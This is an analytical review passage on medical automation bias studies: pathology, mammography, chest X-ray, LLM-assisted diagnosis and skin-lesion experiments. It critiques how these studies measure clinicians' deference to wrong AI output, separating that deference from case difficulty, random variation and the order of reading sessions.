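Another way to analyse paired readings is to count the correct answers that readers changed to wrong ones after seeing wrong AI output. Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024), in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, call such a change a negative consultation. Their 28 participants, 25 of them pathologists, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of stained tissue. The percentage matters because a sample with too few tumour cells can give a false-negative DNA test result.

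Participants worked unaided in the first round and saw an AI estimate in the second, two weeks later. In each round, half of the images had a ten-second countdown. The AI was a working system that made natural errors. It did well on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest, probably because most came from collections not in its training data.

Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true value, because one kind of DNA sequencing needs 25% tumour cells. In 67 of the 560 aided estimates, the participant switched from their first answer to the AI's side of this threshold. The switch corrected an error 29 times and introduced one 38 times. The researchers divided 38 by 560 to get an "automation bias rate" of about 7%.

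This rate is hard to interpret because its denominator is all 560 estimates, although a negative consultation can occur only when the AI is wrong and the first estimate is right. Suppose the AI was wrong on five of the 20 images, giving 140 readings, and participants were initially right in 100 of them. They would then have abandoned 38% of those correct estimates.

Some of the 38 changes may have had nothing to do with the AI. Suppose the true percentage is 30%, and one pathologist's unaided estimates average 30% with a standard deviation of 8 points. About 27% of these estimates will fall below 25% and be wrong. The chance of a correct first estimate followed by a wrong second one is 0.73 × 0.27, or about 20%, even if the pathologist never sees the AI's estimate. If the AI's estimate is also below 25%, each of these changes counts as a negative consultation.

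The estimates in the 38 negative consultations missed the true value by an average of 24 points, so not all of them were just on the wrong side of the cutoff. The average miss was 28 points with the countdown and 19 without it, and Rosbach and colleagues suggest that time pressure worsened the bias. With only 19 cases in each group, the difference is about 1.3 times its standard error and could easily be due to chance.

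### How much of the pull towards the AI is real?

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, returned to the same data to measure anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has seen. Their regression predicted each participant's second estimate from the first estimate and the AI's estimate:

aided estimate = constant + 0.55 × first estimate + 0.44 × AI estimate

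The coefficient on the AI estimate would be above zero even if participants had never seen that estimate, because the AI estimate and both human estimates depend on the true percentage. The AI estimate contains information about the truth that a single human estimate lacks, so it helps to predict the next human estimate. The coefficient of 0.44 therefore does not by itself show that participants gave the AI nearly as much weight as their own first judgment, although the paper interprets it as evidence of this.

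An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose the true percentages have a standard deviation of 25 points across images, and every human and AI estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 17 points. The average absolute error is then about 14 points, as it was for the unaided participants. Regressing a pathologist's second unaided estimate on their first and on an AI estimate they never saw would give each a coefficient of about 0.4. If half the variance in a pathologist's error carried over from one estimate to the next, the AI's coefficient would be about 0.2. Some of the reported 0.44 may well reflect the AI's influence, but the regression cannot show how much.

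Their other measure of reliance has a similar problem:

reliance = change from the first estimate ÷ (change from the first estimate + remaining distance from the AI estimate)

Both the change and the distance are absolute values, so the measure is never negative. If the first estimate is 40% and the AI estimate is 60%, a random move to 50% gives a reliance of 0.5, and a move away from the AI to 30% gives 0.25. The average in the experiment was 0.51. Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that the measure ignores direction. They also found lower reliance among more experienced participants, but less experienced people may simply vary more between estimates.

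The clearest benefit in the experiment was that the average error fell from about 14 points to 12. Some of that improvement may have come from practice, because every participant worked unaided first.

### Committing to an answer before seeing the AI

In a paired design, recording an unaided answer first may change how the reader responds to the AI. A doctor who has just entered a diagnosis may want to defend it, and has already searched the image, so the AI output can no longer cut that search short. Studies that show the output immediately after the first answer, like the Seoul skin trial, may therefore underestimate deference in clinics where the output is visible from the start. Readers in the pathology experiment were probably less committed to their first estimates because they had made them two weeks earlier.

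AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports a study by Pesapane and colleagues in which six breast radiologists saw planted AI errors, before making their own decision in some readings and after it in others. When the wrong advice came first, they followed it in 65 of 180 readings (36%). When it came afterwards, they changed a correct answer to match it in 61 of 180 (34%). The first rate can include radiologists who would have given the same wrong answer unaided, whereas the second counts only those who began with the right one. The similar rates therefore do not show that deciding before seeing the advice is unimportant.

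### Answers that change without any help

Experts often disagree with their own earlier decisions. Alberdi and colleagues found that about 28% of readers' decisions in the UK trial differed between their readings of the same case with and without CAD. They could not rule out random error as the cause because no reader interpreted the cases twice under the same conditions.

The 28% probably includes changes in confidence as well as changes in decision. Readers chose among four options, from a firm "recall" to a firm "no recall", with two less certain options between them. Later counts from the same trial imply that readers switched between recalling and not recalling in only 14% of their paired readings of cancers. For the overall rate of such switches to be 28%, they would have had to switch on about 35% of the normal cases, which seems implausible.

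Even 14% is enough to distort a count that includes changes in only one direction. Under the pathology experiment's method, all 89 changes from right to wrong on the cancers that CAD missed, about 12% of the readings, would count as automation bias. Subtracting the 73 changes from wrong to right leaves a net loss of about 2%.

Case difficulty affects this kind of count too. Suppose a reader has a probability *p* of being right about a case on each unaided reading, and the two readings are otherwise independent. Then

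chance of a right answer followed by a wrong one = *p*(1 − *p*)

The result is about 5% for an easy case with a *p* of 0.95, and 25% for a harder case with a *p* of 0.5. If AI errors are concentrated in harder cases, readers will abandon more correct answers when the AI is wrong than when it is right, even if they never defer to it. The rate of such changes on cases the AI gets right therefore cannot serve as the background rate for cases it gets wrong.

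Subtracting aided from unaided accuracy solves part of the problem, because random changes in the two directions cancel on average. It does not remove a systematic change between the first reading and the second, such as growing reluctance to recall. A second unaided reading of the same AI-wrong cases measures both kinds of background change:

effect of wrong output on initially correct answers = share lost on an aided second reading − share lost on an unaided second reading

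If readers lose 30% of their correct answers when they see wrong AI output and 20% when they see none, the output accounts for a net loss of 10 percentage points. This difference does not show which answers changed because of the AI, partly because AI output can also reduce random variation. In *Mammographic Breast Density Model Using Semi-Supervised Learning Reduces Inter-/Intra-Reader Variability*, seven readers graded breast density more than once, and their average agreement with their own earlier grades (kappa) was 0.83 unaided and 0.95 with AI. The AI may have prevented some random changes while causing other changes.

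Investigators could add a repeat-reading control without lengthening a study. After an unaided first round, they could show each reader the AI output for a different random half of the cases in the second round and withhold it for the rest. In Nottingham, this would have produced about 70 aided and 70 unaided second readings of the cancers that the AI missed. If the readings were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 8 points, small enough to detect a 32-point loss.

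## Two radiology studies that planted wrong AI output

Errors by a real AI system are scarce and tend to fall on hard cases. Taib and colleagues had to use an unusual test set to obtain 28 errors, and their readers were right on fewer than half of those cases even without the AI. Experimenters can avoid both problems by planting errors, which means attaching a wrong output to a case and presenting it to readers as an AI's. They can then decide how many errors to plant, in which patients and in which direction. Yu and colleagues recommended artificially set predictions for this reason.

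Planting errors removes the link between AI error and case difficulty only if the experimenters pick cases without regard to difficulty. If they pick at random, the covariance between the two is zero on average, and so is the difficulty gap. Experimenters who pick by hand may unintentionally restore the link by favoring ambiguous images, because a wrong output has to be believable and is most believable on those. They may also prefer images with an obvious diagnosis, so that they can attribute any reader's mistake to the AI, which would make the difficulty gap negative.

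### Twelve wrong categories among 40 mammograms

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known experiment of this kind. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with help from what they believed was an AI system. They used BI-RADS, a standard scale from 1 (nothing abnormal) to 5 (very probably cancer). The supposed AI's category was right for the first 10 mammograms, the training set, and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

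| Readers | Accuracy, right suggestion | Accuracy, wrong suggestion | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 60 |
| 11 moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 57 |
| 5 very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 37 |

The abstract describes a single set of 40 mammograms, so the 12 with wrong suggestions were presumably the same for every reader. It does not describe how the investigators picked them. Nobody read those 12 without AI, and Dratsch and colleagues acknowledged that they had no comparison group of unaided radiologists, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*.

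One of the 12 mammograms may also be missing from the results. The three accuracies for wrong suggestions match 24 of 121, 30 of 121 and 25 of 55 readings, which would mean 11 mammograms per reader. With 12 per reader, no whole number of correct readings gives any of these percentages.

In a sister experiment, *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023), some of the same researchers showed 92 radiologists the same 15 mammograms in the same order, with a suggested category for each breast. Eight of the 30 suggestions were wrong, four too high and four too low. Six were off by one category, and only two were off by two categories, because the researchers feared that many large errors would destroy trust in the system. They balanced the direction and size of the errors but do not mention balancing how hard the breasts were to classify.

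That experiment had no unaided readings either. Its "control" groups also received AI suggestions and lacked only the explanations or introductory videos being tested. Whenever the suggestion for one breast was wrong, the suggestion for the woman's other breast was right, so comparing readings of the two offers a partial substitute. This comparison would hold breast density and image quality roughly constant, though one breast might contain a much more confusing lesion than the other.

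### How hard would the 12 mammograms have to be?

If difficulty explained the whole gap, the inexperienced readers would have scored 19.8% on the 12 mammograms even without AI, about what they would get by picking one of five categories at random. That would be surprising for readers who got 80% of the other mammograms right, although experienced dermatologists scored only 30% on the skin images that every network had misclassified.

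The very experienced readers would have had to score 45.5% unaided, which is less surprising. Taib and colleagues' readers, who had a median of 14 years' experience, were right on about 46% of the cases the AI got wrong before they saw its output. If the 12 mammograms were as hard as those cases, the wrong suggestions did the very experienced readers no harm.

The selection method matters because random selection would nearly rule out this explanation. If the difficulty of the 40 mammograms had a standard deviation of 25 points, the average difficulty of 12 drawn at random would typically differ from that of the other 28 by about 9 points, and rarely by more than 18. Even if inexperienced readers always read some mammograms correctly and always misread the rest, the typical difference would be only 17 points, so a 60-point gap would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

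Even with random selection, the accuracy gap would not measure the harm done by wrong suggestions, because right suggestions also widen it. In Hou and colleagues' study of voice disorders, the difficulty gap was nearly 17 points and the benefit of right output was 15. If both were as large in the mammography study, wrong suggestions would have lowered accuracy by about 28 points among the inexperienced readers, 25 among the moderately experienced and only 5 among the very experienced. These figures are not estimates for mammography, but they show that even fairly generous allowances for other causes leave some harm to the inexperienced readers, though they could explain the whole gap among the very experienced.

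Comparing the experience groups does not separate deference from case difficulty. When the suggestion was right, the groups were almost equally accurate, although the very experienced readers averaged nearly eleven years of mammography experience and the inexperienced readers only five months. Right suggestions may have helped the beginners match the experts, or those mammograms may have been easy enough for beginners. When the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced group was 26 percentage points more accurate than the least experienced. Beginners may have deferred more, or experience may matter more on hard mammograms.

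The beginners had reason to defer. Diagnostic Imaging reports that they gave the AI's accuracy a median rating of 9 out of 10 and their own skill a 2. The AI was right on 38 of the 50 mammograms, so following it would have been sensible for anyone who expected to do worse alone.

In the experiment, the right and wrong suggestions were attached to different mammograms, though readers may all have seen the same set of images. Accounts have often treated the gap in accuracy between the two groups of mammograms as a change. The Radiological Society of North America's 2023 press release, *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, says accuracy "fell" to less than 20% when the suggestion was wrong. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* goes further, saying that accuracy collapsed "despite the underlying images being identical".

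*Augmentation or erosion?* credits the experiment with "strong internal validity", partly because it compared each reader's results when the suggestions were right and when they were wrong. That comparison controls for the reader's skill but not for the difficulty of the mammograms. The review's own criteria called for studies that compared assisted performance with unassisted performance or standard practice. Its reservations are about the simulated AI, the high error rate and the lack of clinical consequences. Unlike a difference in difficulty, none of these would make readers' results differ between the two sets of mammograms if readers ignored the suggestions.

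### Errors in the direction of the suggestion

A scale with several categories can provide evidence of the AI's influence that a yes-or-no question cannot, because the reader and the AI can both be wrong but give different answers. A reader who misjudges a BI-RADS 3 mammogram may choose 2, 4 or 5. If the AI suggested 4 and most of the readers' errors are 4s, the AI's influence seems a natural explanation.

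Dratsch and colleagues measured readers' "degree of bias" towards the suggestions. When the suggested category was too high, it averaged 4.0 for inexperienced readers, 2.4 for moderately experienced ones and 1.2 for very experienced ones. The inexperienced readers differed statistically significantly from each of the other groups. The measure is probably a total over several mammograms, because 4.0 is too large for a typical shift on one.

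But unaided readers can make the same errors. Suppose 40% of unaided readers correctly rate a mammogram as BI-RADS 3, while 45% choose 4 and 15% choose 2. An experimenter looking for a believable wrong suggestion would probably pick 4, for the same reason so many readers do. Readers who ignored this suggestion would still match it in 45 of every 60 errors, or 75%. An analyst who expected errors to split evenly between the two neighbouring categories would mistake the extra 25 percentage points for the AI's influence.

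This problem is worse at the ends of the scale, where readers' errors and wrong AI suggestions agree in direction even if nobody looks at the AI. The scale stops at 5, so any wrong suggestion or reader error on a BI-RADS 5 mammogram must be too low. At the bottom, Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues used only BI-RADS 2 for breasts without suspicious findings, because radiologists treat 1 and 2 as interchangeable. For those breasts, a wrong suggestion or reader error is meaningful only if it is too high.

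The pattern across experience levels has the same weakness. Beginners may overrate suspicious-looking tissue when they work alone, which would look like bias towards suggestions that were too high. This habit would not make them follow suggestions that were too low, so those suggestions offer a better test of deference. But the abstract reports the difference between experience levels only for suggestions that were too high.

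Agreement with a specific wrong answer becomes good evidence once there is a rate to compare it with:

pull towards the suggestion = share of aided readers who choose the suggested category − share of unaided readers who choose it

If 70% of aided readers rated the invented mammogram as 4, the pull would be 70 − 45 = 25 points. This measure can detect influence that accuracy misses. A reader who would have wrongly chosen 2 but wrongly chooses 4 instead has deferred to the AI without becoming less accurate.

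In the mammography experiment by Pesapane and colleagues, radiologists who saw wrong AI advice before deciding followed it in 36% of readings. The experiment included the necessary unaided session. AuntMinnieEurope reports that the researchers shifted the AI's category by one step on 60 of the 200 mammograms (30%). Unaided accuracy was 86% on the mammograms whose AI output was unchanged. If it was equally high on the other 60, and if accuracy meant choosing the right category, at most 14% of unaided readings there could have matched the wrong suggestion. The AI would then account for at least 22 of the 36 percentage points. Both assumptions are needed because the article does not report how often unaided readings matched the wrong suggestion.

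One drawback of altering a real system's output is that moving the AI's category may have corrected its mistake in cases where it was already one category off.

A finer rating scale gives a more sensitive measure of deference. In *Effect of CAD on performance in ASPECTS reading*, three readers scored CT scans from 100 stroke patients on a 10-point scale of early brain damage. Weeks later they scored the scans again, this time with a simulated computer score 2 points above or below the true one. If investigators choose the direction at random, they can subtract the average change on scans with lowered scores from the average change on scans with raised scores. Practice or growing caution should affect both groups of scans equally and cancel out, so the difference reflects the influence of the computer score. This method works even if the readers' accuracy doesn't change.

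*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with trainee doctors, counts an answer as automation bias whenever it matches the AI's wrong suggestion. That count also needs a comparison rate, which can come from versions of the same case templates where the AI output is correct.

### Ninety chest X-rays read four times

The second experiment included unaided readings, which Dratsch and colleagues' experiment lacked. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (2023), Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues showed six radiologists the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions at least a month apart. Half of the patients had lung cancer. The radiologists said whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan.

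The first session had no AI. In the other three, the word "Normal" or "Abnormal" appeared in a corner of the image, and an experimenter on a video call read the result aloud. Michael Atalay, one of the investigators, had chosen the result for each X-ray, but the radiologists believed they were evaluating several commercial AI programs. He had labeled four cancers "Normal" and eight healthy patients "Abnormal", and labeled the other 78 X-rays correctly.

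The AI output was identical in all three AI sessions, but the researchers presented it differently in each. They told the radiologists that the AI results would be saved, that they would be deleted, or that they would be saved and a box would mark any suspicious area. They excluded one radiologist from the analysis for doubting the cover story.

| Session | Cancers missed (4 the AI called normal) | False alarms (8 the AI called abnormal) |
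|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI, results saved | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI, results deleted | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI, results saved, with box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

These percentages compare the same readers on the same X-rays, so the difficulty gap does not affect them. Wrong output was associated with a loss of 18 to 30 percentage points on the cancers and 29 to 35 on the healthy patients. Every difference from the unaided session was statistically significant except the rise in false alarms with the box (p = 0.052).

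Five radiologists reading four cancers gives only 20 readings per session, so a 2.7% miss rate is about half a reading. The percentages are estimates from a statistical model, and the radiologists probably missed a cancer in one reading without AI and in four to seven with it. A single X-ray could account for much of the rise, because if all five radiologists missed the same cancer, the miss rate would be 25%. The false-alarm rates come from 40 readings per session, of which about 21 were wrong without AI and 32 to 34 with it.

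The small sample limits generalization to other cancers and radiologists more than it limits the conclusion about those studied. Four X-rays cannot represent the range of cancers that a real system would miss. All six participants were colleagues of the investigators and are listed as co-authors, although they learned the purpose of the experiment only after it ended.

### Could the order of the sessions explain the extra errors?

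In Bernstein and colleagues' study, as in Taib and colleagues', the unaided session always came first. In Taib and colleagues' study, a growing reluctance to recall anyone could have produced much of the loss on missed cancers. A shift in readers' willingness to recommend follow-up cannot explain Bernstein and colleagues' results, because both missed cancers and false alarms increased. Readers who became more reluctant would miss more cancers but raise fewer false alarms, and readers who became more willing would do the opposite.

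Fatigue or boredom could increase both kinds of error, but it should also have made readers less accurate when the AI was right. Instead, they became more accurate on those X-rays in all three AI sessions, for cancers and healthy patients alike. Practice could explain that improvement, but not the extra errors on the 12 X-rays where the AI was wrong. Readers' decisions moved towards the AI output whether it was right or wrong, and whether it was "Normal" or "Abnormal", which no general change between sessions explains.

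The session with boxes gives an idea of how much readings can vary for other reasons. The box appeared only when the AI result was "Abnormal", so the four cancers that the AI called normal looked the same as in the other session with saved results. Yet the miss rate was 20.7%, compared with 33.0% in that other session. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that boxes on other X-rays freed attention for the unmarked ones. But the session with boxes always came last, after the radiologists had read every X-ray three times. Practice, the boxes or chance could each have lowered the miss rate. The comparison between saved and deleted results is less exposed to order effects, since three of the five radiologists began with one and two with the other.

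Regression to the mean is a more specific worry. The paper does not say whether Atalay assigned the wrong outputs before or after the unaided session. If he used that session's results to pick cancers that readers had detected, they may have detected some of the four by luck. Suppose each unaided reader had a 33% chance of missing each of the 45 cancers. All five readers would detect a given cancer with a probability of 0.67⁵, or 13.5%, so they would all detect about six of the cancers by luck alone. If the four were chosen from those six, readers would have missed none of them in the first session and would miss about 33% in the next, even if the AI had no effect.

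The false alarms make this account less likely. In the first session, readers recommended a CT scan half the time for the eight healthy patients, so those X-rays were probably not chosen because readers had got them right. Luck in that session therefore cannot readily explain the rise in false alarms, though it could still explain the results for the cancers. A second unaided session would have settled the question for both.

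### Would the effect be larger in clinics?

Bernstein and colleagues argue that their experiment probably understates the effect of wrong AI output. They needed X-rays on which a wrong output could mislead radiologists, so they planted errors on cases that radiologists were more likely to get right. Radiologists are presumably harder to mislead about such cases. Real AI errors fall on harder cases and, by this reasoning, should mislead radiologists more.

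The description fits the four cancers, which unaided readers detected 97% of the time, but not the eight healthy patients, whose X-rays they misread slightly more than half the time. Radiologists may have recommended CT scans freely for all patients, since they had only a frontal view and the experimenters had told them that the patients were smokers aged 55 to 75. If so, the eight may have been no harder than the other healthy patients in the set.

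The inference is also doubtful for the cancers. Readers may be harder to sway on easy cases, but they also start with more correct answers that wrong AI output could change, the reverse of the floor effect in the UK trial. Which effect is larger depends partly on how one measures the loss.

| Measure | Cancers called normal | Healthy patients called abnormal |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided accuracy | 97% | 49% |
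| Points of accuracy lost | 18 to 30 | 29 to 35 |
| Share of unaided accuracy lost | 19% to 31% | 60% to 71% |
| Increase in the odds of an error | 9 to 18 times | 4 to 6 times |

Readers lost a larger share of their accuracy on the healthy patients, the harder group, which agrees with Bernstein and colleagues' reasoning. Measured in odds, the effect was larger on the cancers, the easier group, but the odds for the cancers are very uncertain because they depend on an unaided miss rate of 2.7% (95% confidence interval 0.4% to 16%).

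The two groups also differ in the consequences of following the AI's error. Ordering an unnecessary CT scan is usually a smaller mistake than overlooking a cancer, so an unsure radiologist may accept a wrong "Abnormal" more readily than a wrong "Normal". This could explain the larger share lost on the healthy patients even if difficulty made no difference. A fair test would plant the same kind of error in easy and hard cases.

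Without that test, predictions for real errors vary widely. In the UK trial, unaided readers recalled 43% of the cancers that CAD missed. If wrong output removed the same share of correct answers as it did for the four cancers in Bernstein and colleagues' study, the recall rate for these missed cancers would fall by 8 to 13 percentage points. If it raised the odds of an error by the same factor as in that study, the rate would fall by 36 to 39 points. The measured loss in the UK trial was 2 points, though the software was different and readers had learned to expect frequent false marks from it.

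The artificial setting could have weakened or strengthened the effect. Bernstein and colleagues think it was also weakened because mistakes had no legal or medical consequences. But before each AI session the experimenter told the radiologists that the program performed well, and for every X-ray the experimenter read the program's result aloud and then wrote down their spoken answer. Radiologists may find it easier to disagree with software in an ordinary reading room, without an experimenter listening.

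## Patients and skin images shown with right or wrong AI output

Bernstein and colleagues gave each chest X-ray the same AI result throughout, so they could not compare right and wrong output on the same X-ray. In a counterfactual design, researchers can make that comparison by randomly assigning readers to see either correct or wrong output for the same case. Both sets of readings come from the same cases, so case difficulty is the same for both.

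If every participant sees wrong output on the same few cases, those cases may be harder than the rest. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, doctors and medical students diagnosed 21 images of eardrums. Even without the AI, they were less accurate on the three images later shown with wrong output than on the other 18.

### Right output, wrong output and no output

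Suppose readers diagnose a certain case correctly 70% of the time unaided, 85% of the time with right output and 50% of the time with wrong output. A study with only the two aided versions would find a 35-point difference. Part of this is harm from wrong output, but the rest is a benefit that only the readers with right output received. An unaided version separates the two:

85 − 50 = (85 − 70) + (70 − 50)

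35 = 15 + 20

Right AI output raises accuracy by 15 percentage points and wrong output lowers it by 20, a gap of 35 points. If unaided accuracy had been 84%, the same gap would have consisted of 1 point of benefit and 34 points of harm.

The difference matters to a hospital deciding whether to use the software. If every case were like this one and the AI were wrong on a share *q* of them, the average effect on accuracy would be

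15 × (1 − *q*) − 20 × *q*

which is positive as long as the AI is wrong on fewer than 43% of cases. With unaided accuracy of 84%, the software would help only if it were wrong on fewer than 3%. A study without unaided readings cannot tell these two situations apart.

Investigators can rotate the three versions so that each reader sees each case only once:

| Readers | Cases 1–20 | Cases 21–40 | Cases 41–60 |
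|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | No output | Right | Wrong |
| Group B | Right | Wrong | No output |
| Group C | Wrong | No output | Right |

No reader sees the same case twice, so memory of an earlier reading can't affect the results. Every reader reads some cases in each of the three versions, so differences in skill cancel out too. However, half of the AI output is wrong, and readers may notice. Investigators could instead give each reader wrong output on only 8 of the 40 aided cases, chosen at random. With 30 readers, about four would see wrong output for each case. The 240 readings with wrong output would be enough to detect an average loss of 20 points (the standard error would be about 4 points if the readings were independent), but four readings are too few to estimate the loss on any single case precisely.

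### Physicians offered ChatGPT's advice in Pakistan

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with two of the three versions. Forty-four physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on using AI had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The recommendations were error-free for a randomly chosen half of the physicians, while the researchers had inserted errors in three of the six cases for the other half.

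Graders who did not know each physician's group scored the quality of the diagnostic reasoning. The average score was 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with the flawed set, an adjusted difference of 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with the flawed set. Both groups diagnosed the same six cases, so case difficulty cannot explain either difference.

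These averages seem to cover all six cases, including the three with correct advice in both groups. If the planted errors lowered reasoning scores only on the cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was twice the average, or about 28 points. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT. If the advice had no effect on the rest, the loss on those cases was about 40 points among physicians who consulted it. Both estimates would be too high if physicians who spotted an error also stopped trusting the correct advice, because some of the loss would then have occurred on the other three cases. Comparing the two groups on those three cases would test this.

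The trial had no unaided group, so it cannot show how much of the loss was harm. Akhtar (2025) planned in the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify*, to treat larger differences in score as a sign of stronger automation bias. But a tool that helped greatly when right and did nothing when wrong would also produce a large difference. The abstract's conclusion that wrong advice "significantly degrade[s]" performance is correct only relative to good advice, because the physicians might have scored 73% with no advice.

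A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, used a similar set of six cases but not the counterfactual comparison. Both groups of physicians saw errors in three cases, and one randomly assigned group also saw cues about how accurate the advice was likely to be. The trial therefore tests the effect of the cues but can't isolate the effect of the errors.

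### Standard and biased models for hospital patients

A University of Michigan team led by Sarah Jabbour published a larger randomized study in *JAMA* in 2023. Clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) was causing a patient's acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs cannot supply enough oxygen or clear enough carbon dioxide. The medical news site MDedge reports that 226 clinicians saw AI predictions with explanations and 231 saw them without. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* gives 572 participants, which may include people who dropped out early.

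The clinicians worked at hospitals in 13 US states and had a baseline accuracy of 73%, according to PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024), a summary on a US government patient-safety website. The baseline came from two written cases that each clinician judged without AI. Later cases included predictions from either a standard model or a systematically biased one, which repeats the same kind of mistake. The standard models raised accuracy and the biased models lowered it, according to Gotkine's *Artificial Intelligence Models Improve Clinicians' Diagnostic Accuracy* (2023).

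The study randomly assigned clinicians to see explanations or not, so the two groups should have been comparable. It is unclear whether the same vignettes came with standard predictions for some clinicians and biased predictions for others. If the researchers drew each model's vignettes at random from one pool, the two sets were equally hard on average, but if they chose particular patients to display the bias, those patients may have been harder or easier to diagnose than the rest. It is safer to assume that the study compared similar vignettes rather than identical ones.

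The team's next experiment, reported in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025), has a clearer design. In it, 259 clinicians diagnosed and treated patients from a bank of 45 real cases. Each clinician worked through three random cases without AI and then six with it. The predictions came from a trained model, so its errors were natural. A patient could have any combination of the three diseases, and the model scored each disease separately.

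The main analysis covers the predictions that the researchers had flagged as potentially harmful, nearly all of which were wrong. Clinicians chose the right treatment for 62% of these conditions unaided and 50% when they saw the AI's prediction. Any of the 45 patients could be shown to one clinician without the prediction and to another with it, so case difficulty does not explain the 12-point drop.

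The 95% confidence intervals, 47% to 75% and 36% to 65%, overlap a good deal, but the difference between the two percentages was statistically significant (p < 0.001). Much of the intervals' width probably reflects uncertainty about how hard such patients are to diagnose in general. That uncertainty affects both percentages in the same way, so it largely cancels when the analysis compares the same patients.

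Wrong predictions alone probably lowered accuracy by slightly more than the overall 12 points, because about 11% of the flagged predictions were correct. Jabbour and colleagues included these deliberately to imitate an imperfect filter. If the correct predictions raised accuracy by 5 to 10 points, the wrong ones must have lowered it by 14 or 15.

The unaided accuracy of 62% may also reflect a difference in difficulty, since clinicians in the 2023 study averaged 73% across their unaided vignettes. The comparison is rough because one figure is for treatments and the other is for diagnoses.

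### When "no output" is also a message

The 2025 experiment randomly assigned clinicians to two kinds of AI assistance. One group of 125 saw every prediction. For the other group of 134, the AI withheld the flagged predictions and displayed a message that it deferred to the clinician. Withholding these predictions partly restored accuracy. Both groups had started with the same number of unaided cases, so fatigue or practice cannot explain the difference between them. At least part of the 12-point loss must therefore have come from seeing the predictions.

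But the clinicians who saw the message left significantly more diseases untreated than at the unaided baseline, especially if they had not used AI in their practice before. Perhaps some of them took the lack of an AI prediction as a sign that the disease was unlikely, although everyone in this group had confirmed in advance that it was not. Some readers in the British mammography research had interpreted unmarked films similarly.

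This finding complicates the unaided version of a counterfactual design, because readers may draw conclusions from the missing output if investigators hide it for a random third of cases in an otherwise aided session. It is safer to collect unaided readings in a separate block, with block order randomized, or from separate readers. The same caution applies to withholding AI output for half of the cases in a repeat-reading control.

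### Skin images with switched probabilities

In *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020) introduced errors by altering the output of a real neural network. The network assigned a probability to each of seven diagnoses for a pigmented skin lesion. When the correct diagnosis had the highest probability, the researchers switched the probabilities so that a random incorrect diagnosis had the highest instead.

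The 155 participants ranged from beginners to specialists with more than ten years' experience. They diagnosed each image without the network's probabilities, then again with them. Every test included seven images with unaltered output, one for each diagnosis, and two with switched output. The median participant's accuracy rose by 9.5 percentage points with unaltered output and fell by 6.3 points with switched output. Every experience group was susceptible to switched output, although the most experienced group had only 14 participants.

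The paper does not report whether each image was shown with both right and wrong AI output. This does not affect the loss, which is measured on the same images before and after the output appeared. Comparing the gain with the loss is less reliable, because the two groups of images may have differed in difficulty and mix of diseases.

The benefit of correct output was probably greater than the 9.5-point gain, because the unaltered output included the network's own errors. On a standard test set, the network recognized an average of 78% of the images of each disease, so about one or two of the seven unaltered outputs in a typical test would have been wrong.

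Participants had also committed to an answer first, which may have reduced the AI's influence.

### Making a planted error believable

A network usually confuses two lesions for a reason that a doctor can also see, but an output switched to a random wrong diagnosis might label an obvious melanoma a vascular lesion. Participants could easily dismiss such an error, so the 6.3-point loss may understate the effect of believable errors.

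The switching may also have made the errors too persuasive. Networks tend to assign their highest probabilities when they are right, and a switch moves that high probability to a wrong answer. If the researchers simply exchanged two probabilities, the correct diagnosis also ended up with a very low one. In an earlier experiment in the same paper, participants changed their minds more often when the network gave its top diagnosis a much higher probability than theirs. When the network's top diagnosis differed from theirs, they usually kept their own only if the network ranked it second or third. Natural errors often leave the right answer in second or third place, which would encourage a doctor to keep it. Giving the top probability to the network's second choice instead of a random diagnosis would have made the planted errors more realistic in both respects.

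Researchers can also make errors believable by placing them on cases where a competent reader could reasonably choose either answer. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) did this in a simulation of emergency care for injured children. Thirty-five clinicians decided, under time pressure, whether patients needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. Each saw 12 recommendations, two for each of six patients, and the three wrong ones all concerned decisions that a statistical model had rated as borderline.

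This restores the link between AI error and difficulty. The researchers selected each patient because at least one of the two decisions was borderline. If the other decision was usually clear, about six of the nine correct recommendations concerned clear decisions, but none of the wrong ones did. A fair comparison of right and wrong recommendations would use only the borderline decisions.

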